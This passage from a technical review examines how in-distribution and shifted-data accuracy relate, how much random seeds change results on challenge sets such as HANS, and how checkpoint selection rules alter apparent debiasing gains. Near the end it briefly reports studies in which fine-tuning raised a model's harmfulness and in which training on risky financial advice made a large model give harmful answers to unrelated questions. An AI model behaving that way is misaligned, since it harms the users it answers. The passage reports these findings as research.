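| Vertical line | Underspecification: models with equal ID accuracy rely on different features | Sketches to photographs | Cannot separate good models from bad ones |
| No clear trend | Underspecification, with ID accuracy also spread out | Wildlife cameras, one location to another | Little better than chance |
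| Flat line near zero | The shift is so severe that nothing transfers | Infographics to quick drawings | Makes no difference, since every model fails |
| Falling line | Misspecification: training for ID accuracy favors features that mislead on the shifted data | Camelyon17 | Picks a worse model than others available |

When networks formed a vertical line, Wenzel and colleagues found that their order on shifted data looked largely random from dataset to dataset. They therefore reject the explanation that the ID test is simply too easy to tell the networks apart, since the same networks should then do best across datasets.

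Wenzel and colleagues advise practitioners to maximize ID accuracy, since they saw no trend of shifted accuracy falling as ID accuracy rose. Under the first four patterns, doing so does not lower shifted accuracy, but it raises it only under the first. Where a task had several shifted datasets, a network's accuracy on some of them predicted its accuracy on another better than ID accuracy did. They say trade-offs may exist but expect them to be uncommon in test sets that were not built adversarially, so this expectation does not cover HANS, VQA-CP and similar sets.

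Their choice of models may also have made a negative relationship between the two accuracies hard to see. They ran a large search over learning rates and numbers of epochs on part of the experiments, then kept four combinations that included the best performers for each design. This selection would often have removed models that give up some ID accuracy.

### Trade-offs within one network on Camelyon17

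Teney and colleagues looked for falling lines in real data. They began with ten copies of DenseNet-121, an image network, which the Camelyon17 benchmark team had trained with ten different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each copy from scratch, using ten new seeds and training for one to ten epochs. This gave 1,000 models with standard training (10 × 10 × 10).

They also retrained the last layer with a method that makes the models differ. It trains 24 last layers, or classifiers, at once on the same frozen features. For each training image, it measures which features each classifier's top score is most sensitive to and adds a penalty when two classifiers are sensitive to the same ones. One classifier may then rely on features that the others do not. Repeating this over the same networks, seeds and epochs gave 24,000 more models.

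Teney and colleagues drew a separate plot for each of the ten pretrained networks. Among the models with standard training, the retraining seed made little difference, but ID accuracy rose and OOD accuracy fell over the epochs. These models covered a narrow range of ID accuracy, and the decline was sometimes visible only on enlarged plots. The deliberately varied models covered a much wider range. Their OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy to a peak, then fell as the models fitted the ID data more closely.

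The ten networks also differed greatly in overall OOD accuracy. The OOD axis runs from 45% to 70% in one network's plot and from 65% to 90% in another's. This explains why earlier studies could miss the trade-off. Suppose that one network's ID accuracy rises from 97% to 98% during retraining while its OOD accuracy falls from 75% to 70%, and that another's OOD accuracy falls from 60% to 55% over the same ID range. Each network shows a clear trade-off, but a researcher who plots only the last epoch of both has two points at 98% ID accuracy, one above the other. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the standard models from the tenth epoch, they got a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

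Teney and colleagues' experiment shows convincingly that a study's design can hide an inverse relation between ID and OOD accuracy. It is weaker evidence of how often researchers would encounter one, because the clearest declines come from models trained to be unusual. They chose the strength of the diversity penalty because it gave a wide range of ID accuracies. They also retrained only the last layer, so the experiment shows a trade-off in how to use a fixed set of features, but not whether it would persist if the whole network were trained. They acknowledge that the frequency of such cases is hard to estimate.

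### The best epoch for each accuracy

Teney and colleagues then used ordinary training methods, with no diversity penalty, on five more datasets. They ran every method with ten seeds and plotted both accuracies after every epoch. In each run, they marked the epoch with the highest ID accuracy and the one with the highest OOD accuracy. They reported inverse patterns on four of the five datasets, to very different extents.

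| Dataset | Task and shift | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Assign a paper's abstract to one of 172 categories, from a different period | Clear trade-off within runs and between methods |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird, worst group | Clear trade-off within runs and between methods |
| CivilComments | Toxic or harmless comment, worst group | Trade-off when fine-tuning the whole model, almost none when training only the last layer |
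| WildTime-Yearbook | Male or female in school portraits, from a different period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models |
| WildTime-MIMIC | Whether a patient soon returns to hospital, from a different period | Mostly rising |

The first two rows show a strong trade-off between ID accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data. On both datasets, the epoch with the best ID accuracy typically differed from the epoch with the best shifted accuracy, even within a single run. On Waterbirds, this held for fully fine-tuned networks and for classifiers trained on frozen features. Methods that did better on one accuracy also tended to do worse on the other.

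The group sizes in Waterbirds illustrate this conflict. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images. If a model's accuracy on them rose from 60% to 90%, its ID accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, would rise by about 0.35 points. A half-point drop in accuracy on landbirds on land, which make up 73% of the images, would cancel that gain. The epoch with the best ID accuracy therefore depends mostly on the two largest groups and little on the worst group.

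On the yearbook portraits, the trade-off was slight, but Teney and colleagues point out that it appeared at the highest accuracies, where researchers compare the best methods. On the hospital records, balancing the two outcomes in the training data improved both accuracies, and selecting models on shifted data would have added very little.

Teney and colleagues also criticize studies that assume OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy and then discard the models that could contradict this. In one example, the researchers tuned all their methods for ID accuracy, and every method scored 98% to 99% on ID data. They reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, but one would have been hard to detect over such a narrow range. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking accuracy on several distributions during development instead of relying on a single figure.

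*Accuracy on the wrong line* later found that wrong training labels can reverse the trend between the two accuracies. This happened on a version of FMoW, among other datasets. FMoW is the satellite dataset on which Miller and colleagues had found an R² of 0.984, so a rising trend on one version of a dataset may not hold on a noisier version.

### Whether a rising line means a weak test

Wenzel and colleagues saw no falling lines and suggest that trade-offs between the two accuracies may be uncommon outside adversarially built test sets. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues instead take a strong rising line as a sign that the shift was too mild to penalize reliance on shortcuts. They audited widely used benchmarks and found that most had such a line. The audit covered DomainBed and WILDS, two collections of datasets for comparing training methods. On many of these datasets, standard training also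 had the highest OOD accuracy, as expected if using every available feature did no harm.

They call such benchmarks misspecified, which is confusing because Teney and colleagues use the same word for training that produces a falling line.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes the kind of case that Salaudeen and colleagues have in mind. A model learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays in which many of the affected patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube will also do well on new data from hospitals that treat patients in the same way, but it will fail on undiagnosed patients, who need it most. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest building better tests from outside events that change the usual associations, such as a pandemic.

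The two readings are partly compatible. Wenzel and colleagues ask how often ID and OOD accuracy conflict across the shifts researchers happen to have collected, while Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether those shifts could reveal a shortcut at all. The second group's advice to prefer benchmarks without a rising line carries a risk, because the line can be missing for reasons other than a shortcut. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, random noise with a different structure from the images weakened the line, and so did a test set full of near-duplicate images. A benchmark without a line therefore still needs an argument that a particular shortcut is responsible.

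Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for subsets of OOD data on which ID and OOD accuracy are negatively correlated, in benchmarks where the overall correlation is positive. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model classified correctly. Their algorithm, OODSelect, searches for a subset of a chosen size on which the correlation is as low as possible. To check that the result did not depend on the particular models used, they measured the correlation on models that were not used in the search. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

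| OOD test set | Examples | Largest subset with a falling line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, finding or no finding | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, everyday objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
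| PACS, objects in different styles | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full test set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. Models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. The selected wildlife photographs included partly hidden animals and infrared shots, and mostly excluded centered animals in daylight.

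The two accuracies remained strongly positively correlated on random subsets, but their correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong. The check on these hard examples matters because mislabeled examples could also produce a negative correlation, since better models disagree with wrong labels more often. When Salaudeen and colleagues searched for subsets using some families of networks and tested them on others, the effect weakened but did not disappear.

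The subset sizes can, however, overstate how many examples follow the falling trend. An example that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, adds the same amount to each model's score and leaves the direction of the trend unchanged. If better models do worse on a subset of 100 examples, adding 900 that all models get right still gives a falling line. The 77% for chest X-rays is therefore an upper limit on the share of patients for whom a more accurate model is a worse one, and the true share could be much lower. The preprint states that the rising line "is often" an artifact of combining different examples, but the published abstract weakens this to "can be".

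Salaudeen and colleagues recommend using the large subsets as separate test sets. Used alone, such a test would have a flaw similar to VQA-CP's. On a subset chosen so that higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy, a researcher can usually raise the score by making the model worse on ordinary data. They therefore ask for methods that improve accuracy both on the subset and on average.

They also tested vision-language models that had not been trained on these tasks, and found positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00, between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected subsets. They do not take this as a sign of robustness, because neither set of images is in-distribution for a model trained on neither, and both would be in-distribution if the model had seen the public datasets during pretraining.

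### A trend across models and a single debiasing method

The models on these plots differ mostly in design, training length, hyperparameters or amount of data. A debiasing method changes which features a model relies on, so its result need not follow the trend. Where the points lie close to the line, researchers can measure how far a model lies above it, which they call effective robustness. The example below uses a line through the origin with a slope of 0.7 on the probit scale.

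| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy that the line predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Method A | 92% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Method B | 88% | 81.5% | 79.5% |

Method A is the better choice because it is more accurate on both tests. Its OOD gain is no larger than the line predicts for a model with 92% ID accuracy, so the gain is not evidence that the model relies less on a shortcut. Method B gains nothing on the shifted data and loses two points on ordinary data, so it is not worth deploying in this form. But it is more accurate on the shifted data than other models with the same ID accuracy, which suggests that the method has changed what the model relies on and might be worth combining with a stronger network.

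Even a line that fits very closely is too imprecise to settle small differences between models. If the OOD accuracies in a study have a standard deviation of 1 on the probit scale (the distance between 50% and 84.1%), an R² of 0.99 still leaves models scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 0.1. That is about 3 points for a model with 75% OOD accuracy, and many published debiasing gains are no larger.

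McCoy, Min and Linzen compared 100 BERT runs that differed only in their seeds. The runs were nearly equal on MNLI but far apart on HANS, so they form a roughly vertical line when HANS accuracy is plotted against MNLI accuracy. With this much variation between seeds, comparing one debiased run with one standard run is almost meaningless, because a debiased run that scores higher on HANS may be another point on the same line.

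Where OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, a method can gain OOD accuracy and lose ID accuracy without doing anything that standard training could not do. On Camelyon17, standard models retrained for fewer epochs were better on the new hospital and slightly worse on the old ones than models trained for longer. A debiased model with the same trade-off may only match an earlier checkpoint from standard training. To rule this out, a researcher can compare it with standard checkpoints that have the same ID accuracy, including those from the middle of training.

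## What repeated training runs show

The simplest way to find out how much of an OOD score comes from chance is to retrain the model with a new seed and change nothing else. For BERT and similar models, repeated runs have almost the same ID accuracy but can differ widely on a challenge set.

### One hundred runs of BERT

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, for three epochs each. Every run began from the same pretrained weights, and the seed changed only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the classifier, the small final layer that turns BERT's output into a label. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's held-out matched development set.

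The runs also mostly agreed about individual examples. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of them. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and all were wrong on 526, which together make up 72% of the set. Some of the 526 probably have incorrect labels. In others, the hypothesis reuses the premise's words with a different meaning, for example by swapping the names of two horses.

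On HANS, the runs were nearly perfect on the entailment pairs. The table gives their accuracy on the non-entailment pairs.

| Non-entailment pairs in HANS | Lowest run (%) | Highest run (%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| – prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| – relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
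| – conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| – passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Subsequence, all | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent, all | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

In a subject-object swap, the correct answer is that "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". One run got none of these pairs right and another got 66.2%, although their MNLI scores differed by at most 1.2 points. Every run failed on the passive examples, so the seed made little difference there.

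Average accuracy over all of HANS hides most of this variation. The lexical overlap pairs with the answer "non-entailment" make up a sixth of the set, so a standard deviation of 12 points on them contributes only about 2 points to the standard deviation of the overall score. If a paper reports only average HANS accuracy, its results can therefore look much more stable than they are on these pairs, which matter most.

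### Ten seeds, eight models and twelve challenge sets

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, tested whether this instability was limited to BERT or to HANS. They trained eight models on MNLI and SNLI together, with ten seeds each, and tested every run on three standard sets and twelve challenge sets. Some results are shown below as mean accuracy and standard deviation over the ten runs. ESIM is an older network without pretraining, and the numerical set tests reasoning about quantities.

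| Model | MNLI, matched | HANS | Numerical set | Normalized deviation, numerical set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 77.4 ± 0.32 | 49.9 ± 0.15 | 21.0 ± 1.00 | 2.8 |
| BERT, base size | 84.7 ± 0.24 | 62.3 ± 1.51 | 39.0 ± 3.76 | 13.7 |
| RoBERTa, base size | 87.6 ± 0.12 | 72.5 ± 1.02 | 52.8 ± 3.39 | 25.8 |
| BERT, large | 86.6 ± 0.17 | 72.4 ± 1.78 | 49.6 ± 4.20 | 21.9 |
| RoBERTa, large | 90.0 ± 0.17 | 75.9 ± 0.99 | 61.3 ± 5.25 | 27.4 |

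The last column adjusts for the size of the test set. If a model's predictions on different examples varied independently, the standard deviation of its accuracy would shrink with the square root of the number of examples. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide the deviation on a challenge set by the deviation on MNLI, then multiply the result by the square root of the challenge set's size divided by MNLI's. For large RoBERTa, the deviation is 5.25 on the numerical set and 0.17 on MNLI, a ratio of about 31. The numerical set has 7,596 examples and MNLI has 9,815, so the adjusted ratio is about 27, the highest in the study.

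More accurate models were not consistently more stable. The most accurate model in this table, large RoBERTa, had the widest spread on the numerical set. ESIM was the most stable on HANS, but its score of 49.9% is about what a model gets by answering "entailment" every time. A small spread on a challenge set can mean that every run follows the shortcut.

Some challenge sets were as stable as the standard ones. BERT's normalized deviation was 0.95 on SNLI-hard, the SNLI counterpart of MNLI-hard. It was 1.03 on a numerical test made from real-world text but 13.17 on one made from artificial sentences. Researchers had generated most of the unstable sets from rules.

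### How correlated predictions inflate the variance

Zhou and colleagues explain the difference with a decomposition of the variance. Let *Cᵢ* be 1 if a run gets example *i* right and 0 if it gets it wrong. A run's accuracy on *N* examples is the average of the *Cᵢ*. The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances over all pairs of its terms, including each term paired with itself. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

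Var(Acc) = (1/*N*²) Σ Var(*Cᵢ*) + (2/*N*²) Σ Cov(*Cᵢ*, *Cⱼ*)

The first sum is over individual examples, and the second is over all pairs of different examples, counting each pair once. The first term is what the variance would be if the predictions on different examples were unrelated. The second term is positive if runs that get one example right also tend to get others right.

The first term is small for a large test set. If a share *p* of runs gets an example right, the variance for that example is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25, so the first term is at most 0.25/*N*. For the 30,000 pairs of HANS, this is a standard deviation of at most 0.29 points, so any larger spread must come from covariance.

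Suppose a test set has 1,000 examples and half of the runs get each one right. If the examples vary independently, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs is 1.6 points. If they come from ten templates that vary independently, and a run gets all 100 examples from a template right or all 100 wrong, it is 15.8 points. If each run gets all 1,000 examples right or all 1,000 wrong, it is 50 points.

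The table gives the figures for BERT. The last column is the total variance divided by the independent variance.

| Test set | Examples | Total deviation (points) | Independent part (points) | Ratio of variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| SNLI-hard | 3,261 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| Numerical, real-world text | 1,384 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| Numerical, artificial sentences | 8,318 | 3.47 | 0.31 | 125 |
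| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 228 |

On HANS, correlation between predictions makes the variance in accuracy between runs more than 200 times what it would be if predictions were independent. Individual predictions are no less stable on HANS than on MNLI, but those that change from run to run on HANS change together. The average variance per example, which is the independent variance multiplied by the number of examples, is about 0.03 on both sets. An example that 97% of runs answer the same way has this variance.

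Zhou and colleagues also plotted the correlation between the predictions on every pair of examples. The correlations were low throughout MNLI, but HANS had blocks of highly correlated examples that matched its templates. The pair of HANS examples with the highest covariance, 0.278, comes from two different templates. In one example, "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited" entails "The author encouraged the lawyer". In the other, "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager" does not entail "The senators supported the manager". With ten runs, 0.278 is the highest possible sample covariance, and it occurs when five runs get both examples right and the other five get both wrong.

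Generating more sentences from the same templates would therefore barely reduce the deviation between runs. Doubling HANS to 60,000 pairs would halve the independent variance but leave the average covariance between pairs unchanged, and the total deviation would still round to 1.51 points. In terms of variation between runs, HANS is about as informative as 130 unrelated examples. New templates could reduce the deviation if a run's accuracy on them were only weakly correlated with its accuracy on the old ones.

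The covariance also reflects real differences between the models, not only measurement error. A run that has learned to use word order will get most subject-object swaps right, while a run that has not will get most of them wrong. A test with 30,000 pairs measures each run's accuracy on those templates very precisely, so the remaining uncertainty is about which model the next run will produce.

### Pretraining with different seeds

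The 100 BERT runs and the ten-seed runs all started from published pretrained weights, so their spread reflects only the randomness of fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models would vary even more if the pretraining were also repeated. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) tested this by pretraining BERT 25 times with different initial weights and data orders. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task and measured how often two runs made the same prediction.

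| Agreement between two runs (%) | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6 | 90.1 |
| Quora question pairs | 95.0 | 94.1 |
| HANS, all pairs | 92.2 | 88.1 |
| HANS, non-entailment pairs | 88.3 | 81.9 |

A new pretraining seed lowered agreement by 3.5 points on MNLI and 6.4 points on the non-entailment half of HANS. On both sets, disagreement was roughly half as much again as fine-tuning alone causes. Accuracy on the non-entailment pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

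The pretraining seed also affected results on a test of gender bias in coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Sellam and colleagues measured the correlation between a system's choices and the gender statistics of occupations, and averaged it over five runs for each of 25 pretrained models. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. When they averaged random sets of five runs instead, regardless of pretraining seed, the standard deviation was only 0.05, so most of the variance came from pretraining.

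Sellam and colleagues distinguish claims about an artifact, meaning one set of pretrained weights, from claims about the procedure that produced it. The originally released BERT did better than all 25 of their models on the Quora task and worse than all 25 on a reading comprehension task, although differences in the training setup may explain part of this. Most debiasing studies of BERT fine-tune that one released model, so their results strictly apply only to methods used on those weights, even when the studies use many fine-tuning seeds.

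### Runs that form two groups

The average result of several runs may not be typical of any of them. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained image networks to decide whether two objects in a picture were identical. They trained each network on one kind of object, such as random closed curves, and tested it on that kind and three others, including handwritten characters and photographs. The best combination was a vision transformer pretrained to match images with captions and then fine-tuned on the curves. Its median accuracy over five seeds was 99.6% on new curves and at least 96.7% on each of the other kinds.

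Four of the five runs scored close to 100% on all three unfamiliar kinds of object, and the fifth did much worse on all three. The second-best combination, a convolutional network fine-tuned on handwritten characters, also split, with three good runs and two bad ones. Every run started from the same weights, and only the order of the training images changed. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that this order can determine whether a network finds the general solution.

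The reported results are medians, which show how a typical run performs but hide rare failures. If four runs scored 99% and one scored 60%, the median would be 99% and the mean 91%. A reader could not tell from either figure that one run in five had failed, and five runs are too few to estimate how often such failures occur.

Debiasing methods are also harder to compare when runs fall into two groups. Suppose that every run scores either 45% or 10% on a challenge set, and that 30% of standard runs and 60% of debiased runs score 45%. The means are then 20.5% and 31%. A method that made every run slightly better could produce the same 10.5-point gain. Someone who plans to train one model would want to know which had happened, and would need the scores of the individual runs to find out.

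### Separate regions of the loss surface

McCoy and colleagues suggested that training has many equally good solutions, and that the seed determines which one a run reaches. Each point on the loss surface is one setting of all the model's weights, and the height is the loss at that setting. Training moves downhill until it settles in a basin. If the surface has several basins of about the same depth, small differences at the start can lead to different ones.

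Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for such basins among the same 100 BERT models. They took two models with weights θ_A and θ_B and computed the loss along the straight line between them, αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α from 0 to 1. If both models lie in one basin, the loss at each point stays near or below the average of the two models' losses, weighted by α and 1 − α, whereas it rises above that average if a barrier separates them. The height of the barrier is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds the weighted average. For example, if two models had losses of 0.40 and 0.42 and the model halfway between them had a loss of 0.60, the barrier would be at least 0.19.

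The researchers first compared the five models with the best accuracy on the lexical overlap part of HANS and the five with the worst. Pairs from the same group were well connected, while mixed pairs tended to have a barrier between them, as measured on ordinary MNLI data. The researchers then clustered the full set of models automatically, using only the barriers on the MNLI validation set, and found two clusters. A model's position relative to the clusters predicted its HANS accuracy much better than did the sharpness of its minimum, a property that other researchers have linked to generalization.

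Models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence roughly as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster are sensitive to sentence structure, so they do better on lexical overlap, but they tend to follow the constituent shortcut instead. Calling them "generalizing" therefore overstates how well they generalize. The best of the 100 runs reached only 55% on the lexical overlap pairs, where random guessing would give 50%.

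The same split appeared on the Quora task, where a model's cluster predicted its accuracy on PAWS. Juneja and colleagues also tracked the Quora models during training. Models near the border between the clusters sometimes drifted toward the better one, but those near the center of either cluster moved further in. Training for longer would therefore not fix most of the poor runs.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 runs and joined the early layers of one model to the late layers of another. When the join was early, the combined model lost almost no accuracy on MNLI. When more than about three quarters of the layers came from the first model, combinations of a good and a bad run lost a significant amount of accuracy, while combinations of two good or two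 bad runs still lost almost none. Good and bad runs seem to build similar features at first and diverge only in the last layers.

This evidence supports the idea of several basins, but it has limits. Juneja and colleagues found that ID performance also differed between the clusters. HANS accuracy changed gradually with distance from the border between them. It is not known why a run ends up in one basin or the other. Earlier work on image classification had mostly found that fine-tuning from one pretrained model leads to a single basin, so some tasks may not have several.

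### Fine-tuned large language models

The 100-run study used a BERT model that is small by current standards, and a stronger pretrained model might reach the same solution more consistently across runs. Repeating the study with a large language model would test this, but *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that fine-tuning such models takes a lot of compute and that comparisons across several seeds are rare. The measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly cover three to five runs, and few include both an ID test and a test of a known shortcut.

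ID accuracy is not always as stable as the MNLI result suggests. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports accuracy over five seeds on two collections of language tasks. The variance was 0.07 on the Quora task (a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point) and 18.22 on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset (about 4.3 points). No seed was consistently better than the others, including 42, which many researchers use by habit. MultiBERTs also shows instability on RTE, where two runs with the same pretraining seed agreed on only 74.3% of examples. Stable ID accuracy is therefore typical of large datasets such as MNLI, and a wide spread on a small challenge set may have nothing to do with the shift.

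Results are mixed on tests that differ from the training data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had a harmfulness score of either 0.73 or 0.82 after four epochs on the same instruction data, depending on the seed. Part of this gap comes from randomness in the generated answers. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every run, but the size of the increase varied. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes reruns of a fine-tuning recipe with only the seed changed, tested on a fixed benchmark with no randomness in the answers. The variation between runs was about twice the usual error bar, which covers only the choice of test questions.

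*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) found much less variation between runs. It measures how far fine-tuning shifts a Llama model's internal representations of 24 social groups toward or away from bias. Over three seeds, the average shift had a standard deviation of 0.013 on one training dataset and 0.024 on another, while the averages for the two datasets differed by 0.38. The average over the 24 groups is therefore reliable, but as the HANS figures show, some parts of a stable average can still vary widely. The measure also covers the model's representations, not its answers.

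Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for alternative solutions in a much larger model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, which also makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They varied how the learning rate changed during training and looked for a run that behaved much better than another despite an equal or lower training loss. They found none, and the largest such difference shrank as they evaluated more answers, as it would if it were sampling noise. Training loss on the narrow task largely determined the broader behavior. This is evidence against several basins with different behavior in that setting, though the researchers varied the learning rate schedule and not the seed. Earlier work that they cite found that training reaches general misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment, so results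 on this task may depend less on chance than results on MNLI do.

The clearest recent evidence that the gap persists comes from small models. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 six-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds on made-up statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the OOD test mixed the two regions.

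The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, and the median ID accuracy after fine-tuning was 89%. OOD accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of the 278 models never rose clearly above the floor. Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of OOD accuracy. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, two were among the 15 best on the OOD test, about as many as expected by chance.

Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each. Good and bad models stayed that way whatever the seed, and only borderline models varied much. Fine-tuning seeds alone made a large difference to BERT's results on HANS, so the released BERT might be a borderline model for lexical overlap, although nobody has tested this. Neither the initial weights nor the data order alone determined a pretrained model's quality. When Yang and Park combined the initial weights of ten runs with the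 data orders of the others, the original scores did not predict how well the weights or the orders would do in new combinations.

To test the cause directly, they trained two poor models to imitate the internal representations of a good one before and during fine-tuning, which raised their OOD accuracy to 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at 7%. They repeated the experiment with Pythia, a family of language models pretrained on ordinary text. In the 160-million-parameter model, training a weak seed to imitate a strong seed's representations raised accuracy on an OOD reasoning test from 25.6% to 40.3%, compared with a control in which the weak model imitated itself. The transfer worked only from the deep layers, where the good and bad BERT runs also diverged.

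In small transformers, including the BERT models that Ravuru and Srivastava trained in 2026, OOD accuracy therefore still varies between runs while ID accuracy stays stable. Studies of language models with billions of parameters show that the seed can change behavior after fine-tuning by several points. They do not yet show whether this happens while ID accuracy stays the same, because none of them measured both over many runs.

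### What repeated runs leave out when the settings are fixed

A standard deviation over seeds measures only the variation between runs of one training recipe. Zhou and colleagues used a batch size of 32 and the same peak learning rate for every transformer, and say that tuning these settings made little difference in preliminary experiments. Other studies suggest that the recipe can matter more than the seed. Ravuru and Srivastava's average for standard BERT on HANS was nine points below the averages from Utama and colleagues and from Lyu and colleagues, although the standard deviation between seeds was under two points in each study. More seeds would have made each average more precise but would not have narrowed this gap.

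Training a standard and a debiased model 20 times each at one learning rate shows only which is better at that learning rate. The standard model might catch up at another, or the debiased model might have needed a different penalty. Repeated runs at the same settings also cannot show whether the bad outcomes are avoidable, since a lower learning rate or a different schedule might lead nearly every run to the better basin.

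Researchers would have to repeat the hyperparameter search as well as the final training to measure how much results vary with the choice of settings. Tartaglini and colleagues tried 30 combinations of learning rate, schedule and optimizer for each network, picked the one with the best ID validation accuracy, and trained it with five seeds. The five runs show only how much results vary for that combination. A new search with different seeds might have picked another combination, whose OOD accuracy might have been quite different.

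The number of training steps is usually fixed too. Zhou and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 steps and found that accuracy on the numerical set could change dramatically between checkpoints of a single run, while accuracy on MNLI hardly changed. Some of the spread between final scores may therefore come from when training happened to stop.

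## Choosing a checkpoint: the same runs under different rules

A researcher who has saved several checkpoints from each run has to choose which one to report. Applying several selection rules to the same checkpoints shows how much of a result comes from the rule, and it requires no further training. A debiasing gain can disappear or grow depending on the rule.

### How ID selection can hide a gain

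Late in training, ID accuracy hardly changes, while OOD accuracy may still swing by several points from one checkpoint to the next. The numbers below are invented and represent one run of standard training and one run of a debiasing method, with six checkpoints each.

| Checkpoint (invented) | Standard, ID | Standard, OOD | Debiased, ID | Debiased, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.6 | 56 | 81.9 | 62 |
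| 2 | 83.9 | 62 | 83.3 | 71 |
| 3 | 84.3 | 57 | 84.0 | 68 |
| 4 | 84.5 | 61 | 84.2 | 61 |
| 5 | 84.4 | 58 | 84.1 | 69 |
| 6 | 84.4 | 60 | 84.1 | 67 |

Five rules give five different answers about the OOD gain.

| Selection rule | Standard | Debiased | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ID accuracy | 61 | 61 | 0 |
| Last checkpoint | 60 | 67 | 7 |
| Mean of all six checkpoints | 59 | 66.3 | 7.3 |
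| Highest OOD accuracy (oracle) | 62 | 71 | 9 |
| ID rule for standard, oracle for debiased | 61 | 71 | 10 |

The debiased model is ahead at five of the six checkpoints, but ID selection picks the one where the two models tie, because that checkpoint is 0.1 points more accurate on ID data than the next best one. On MNLI's matched development set, 0.1 points is about ten examples out of 9,815. The choice is close to random with respect to OOD accuracy, so averaging the comparison over many seeds would probably show a gain of about 7 points.

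Running more seeds does not help when ID selection systematically favors the shortcut. If the shortcut carries information that the model cannot get elsewhere, discouraging it more strongly lowers ID accuracy, so a researcher who tunes the strength on ID data will choose the weakest setting, which is nearly standard training. On VQA-CP, held-out ID accuracy fell with each increase in the random-image penalty, so ID selection would have switched the method off. The same bias can affect the choice of epoch within a single run. On Waterbirds, the epoch with the best ID accuracy typically did not have the best worst-group accuracy.

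### Selecting BERT checkpoints on MNLI or on the challenge set

Zhou and colleagues measured how well accuracy on one dataset predicts accuracy on another over the course of training. They ranked each run's checkpoints by accuracy on each dataset, computed the rank correlation between each pair of datasets, and averaged it over the seeds. A correlation of 1 means the checkpoints rank in the same order on both datasets.

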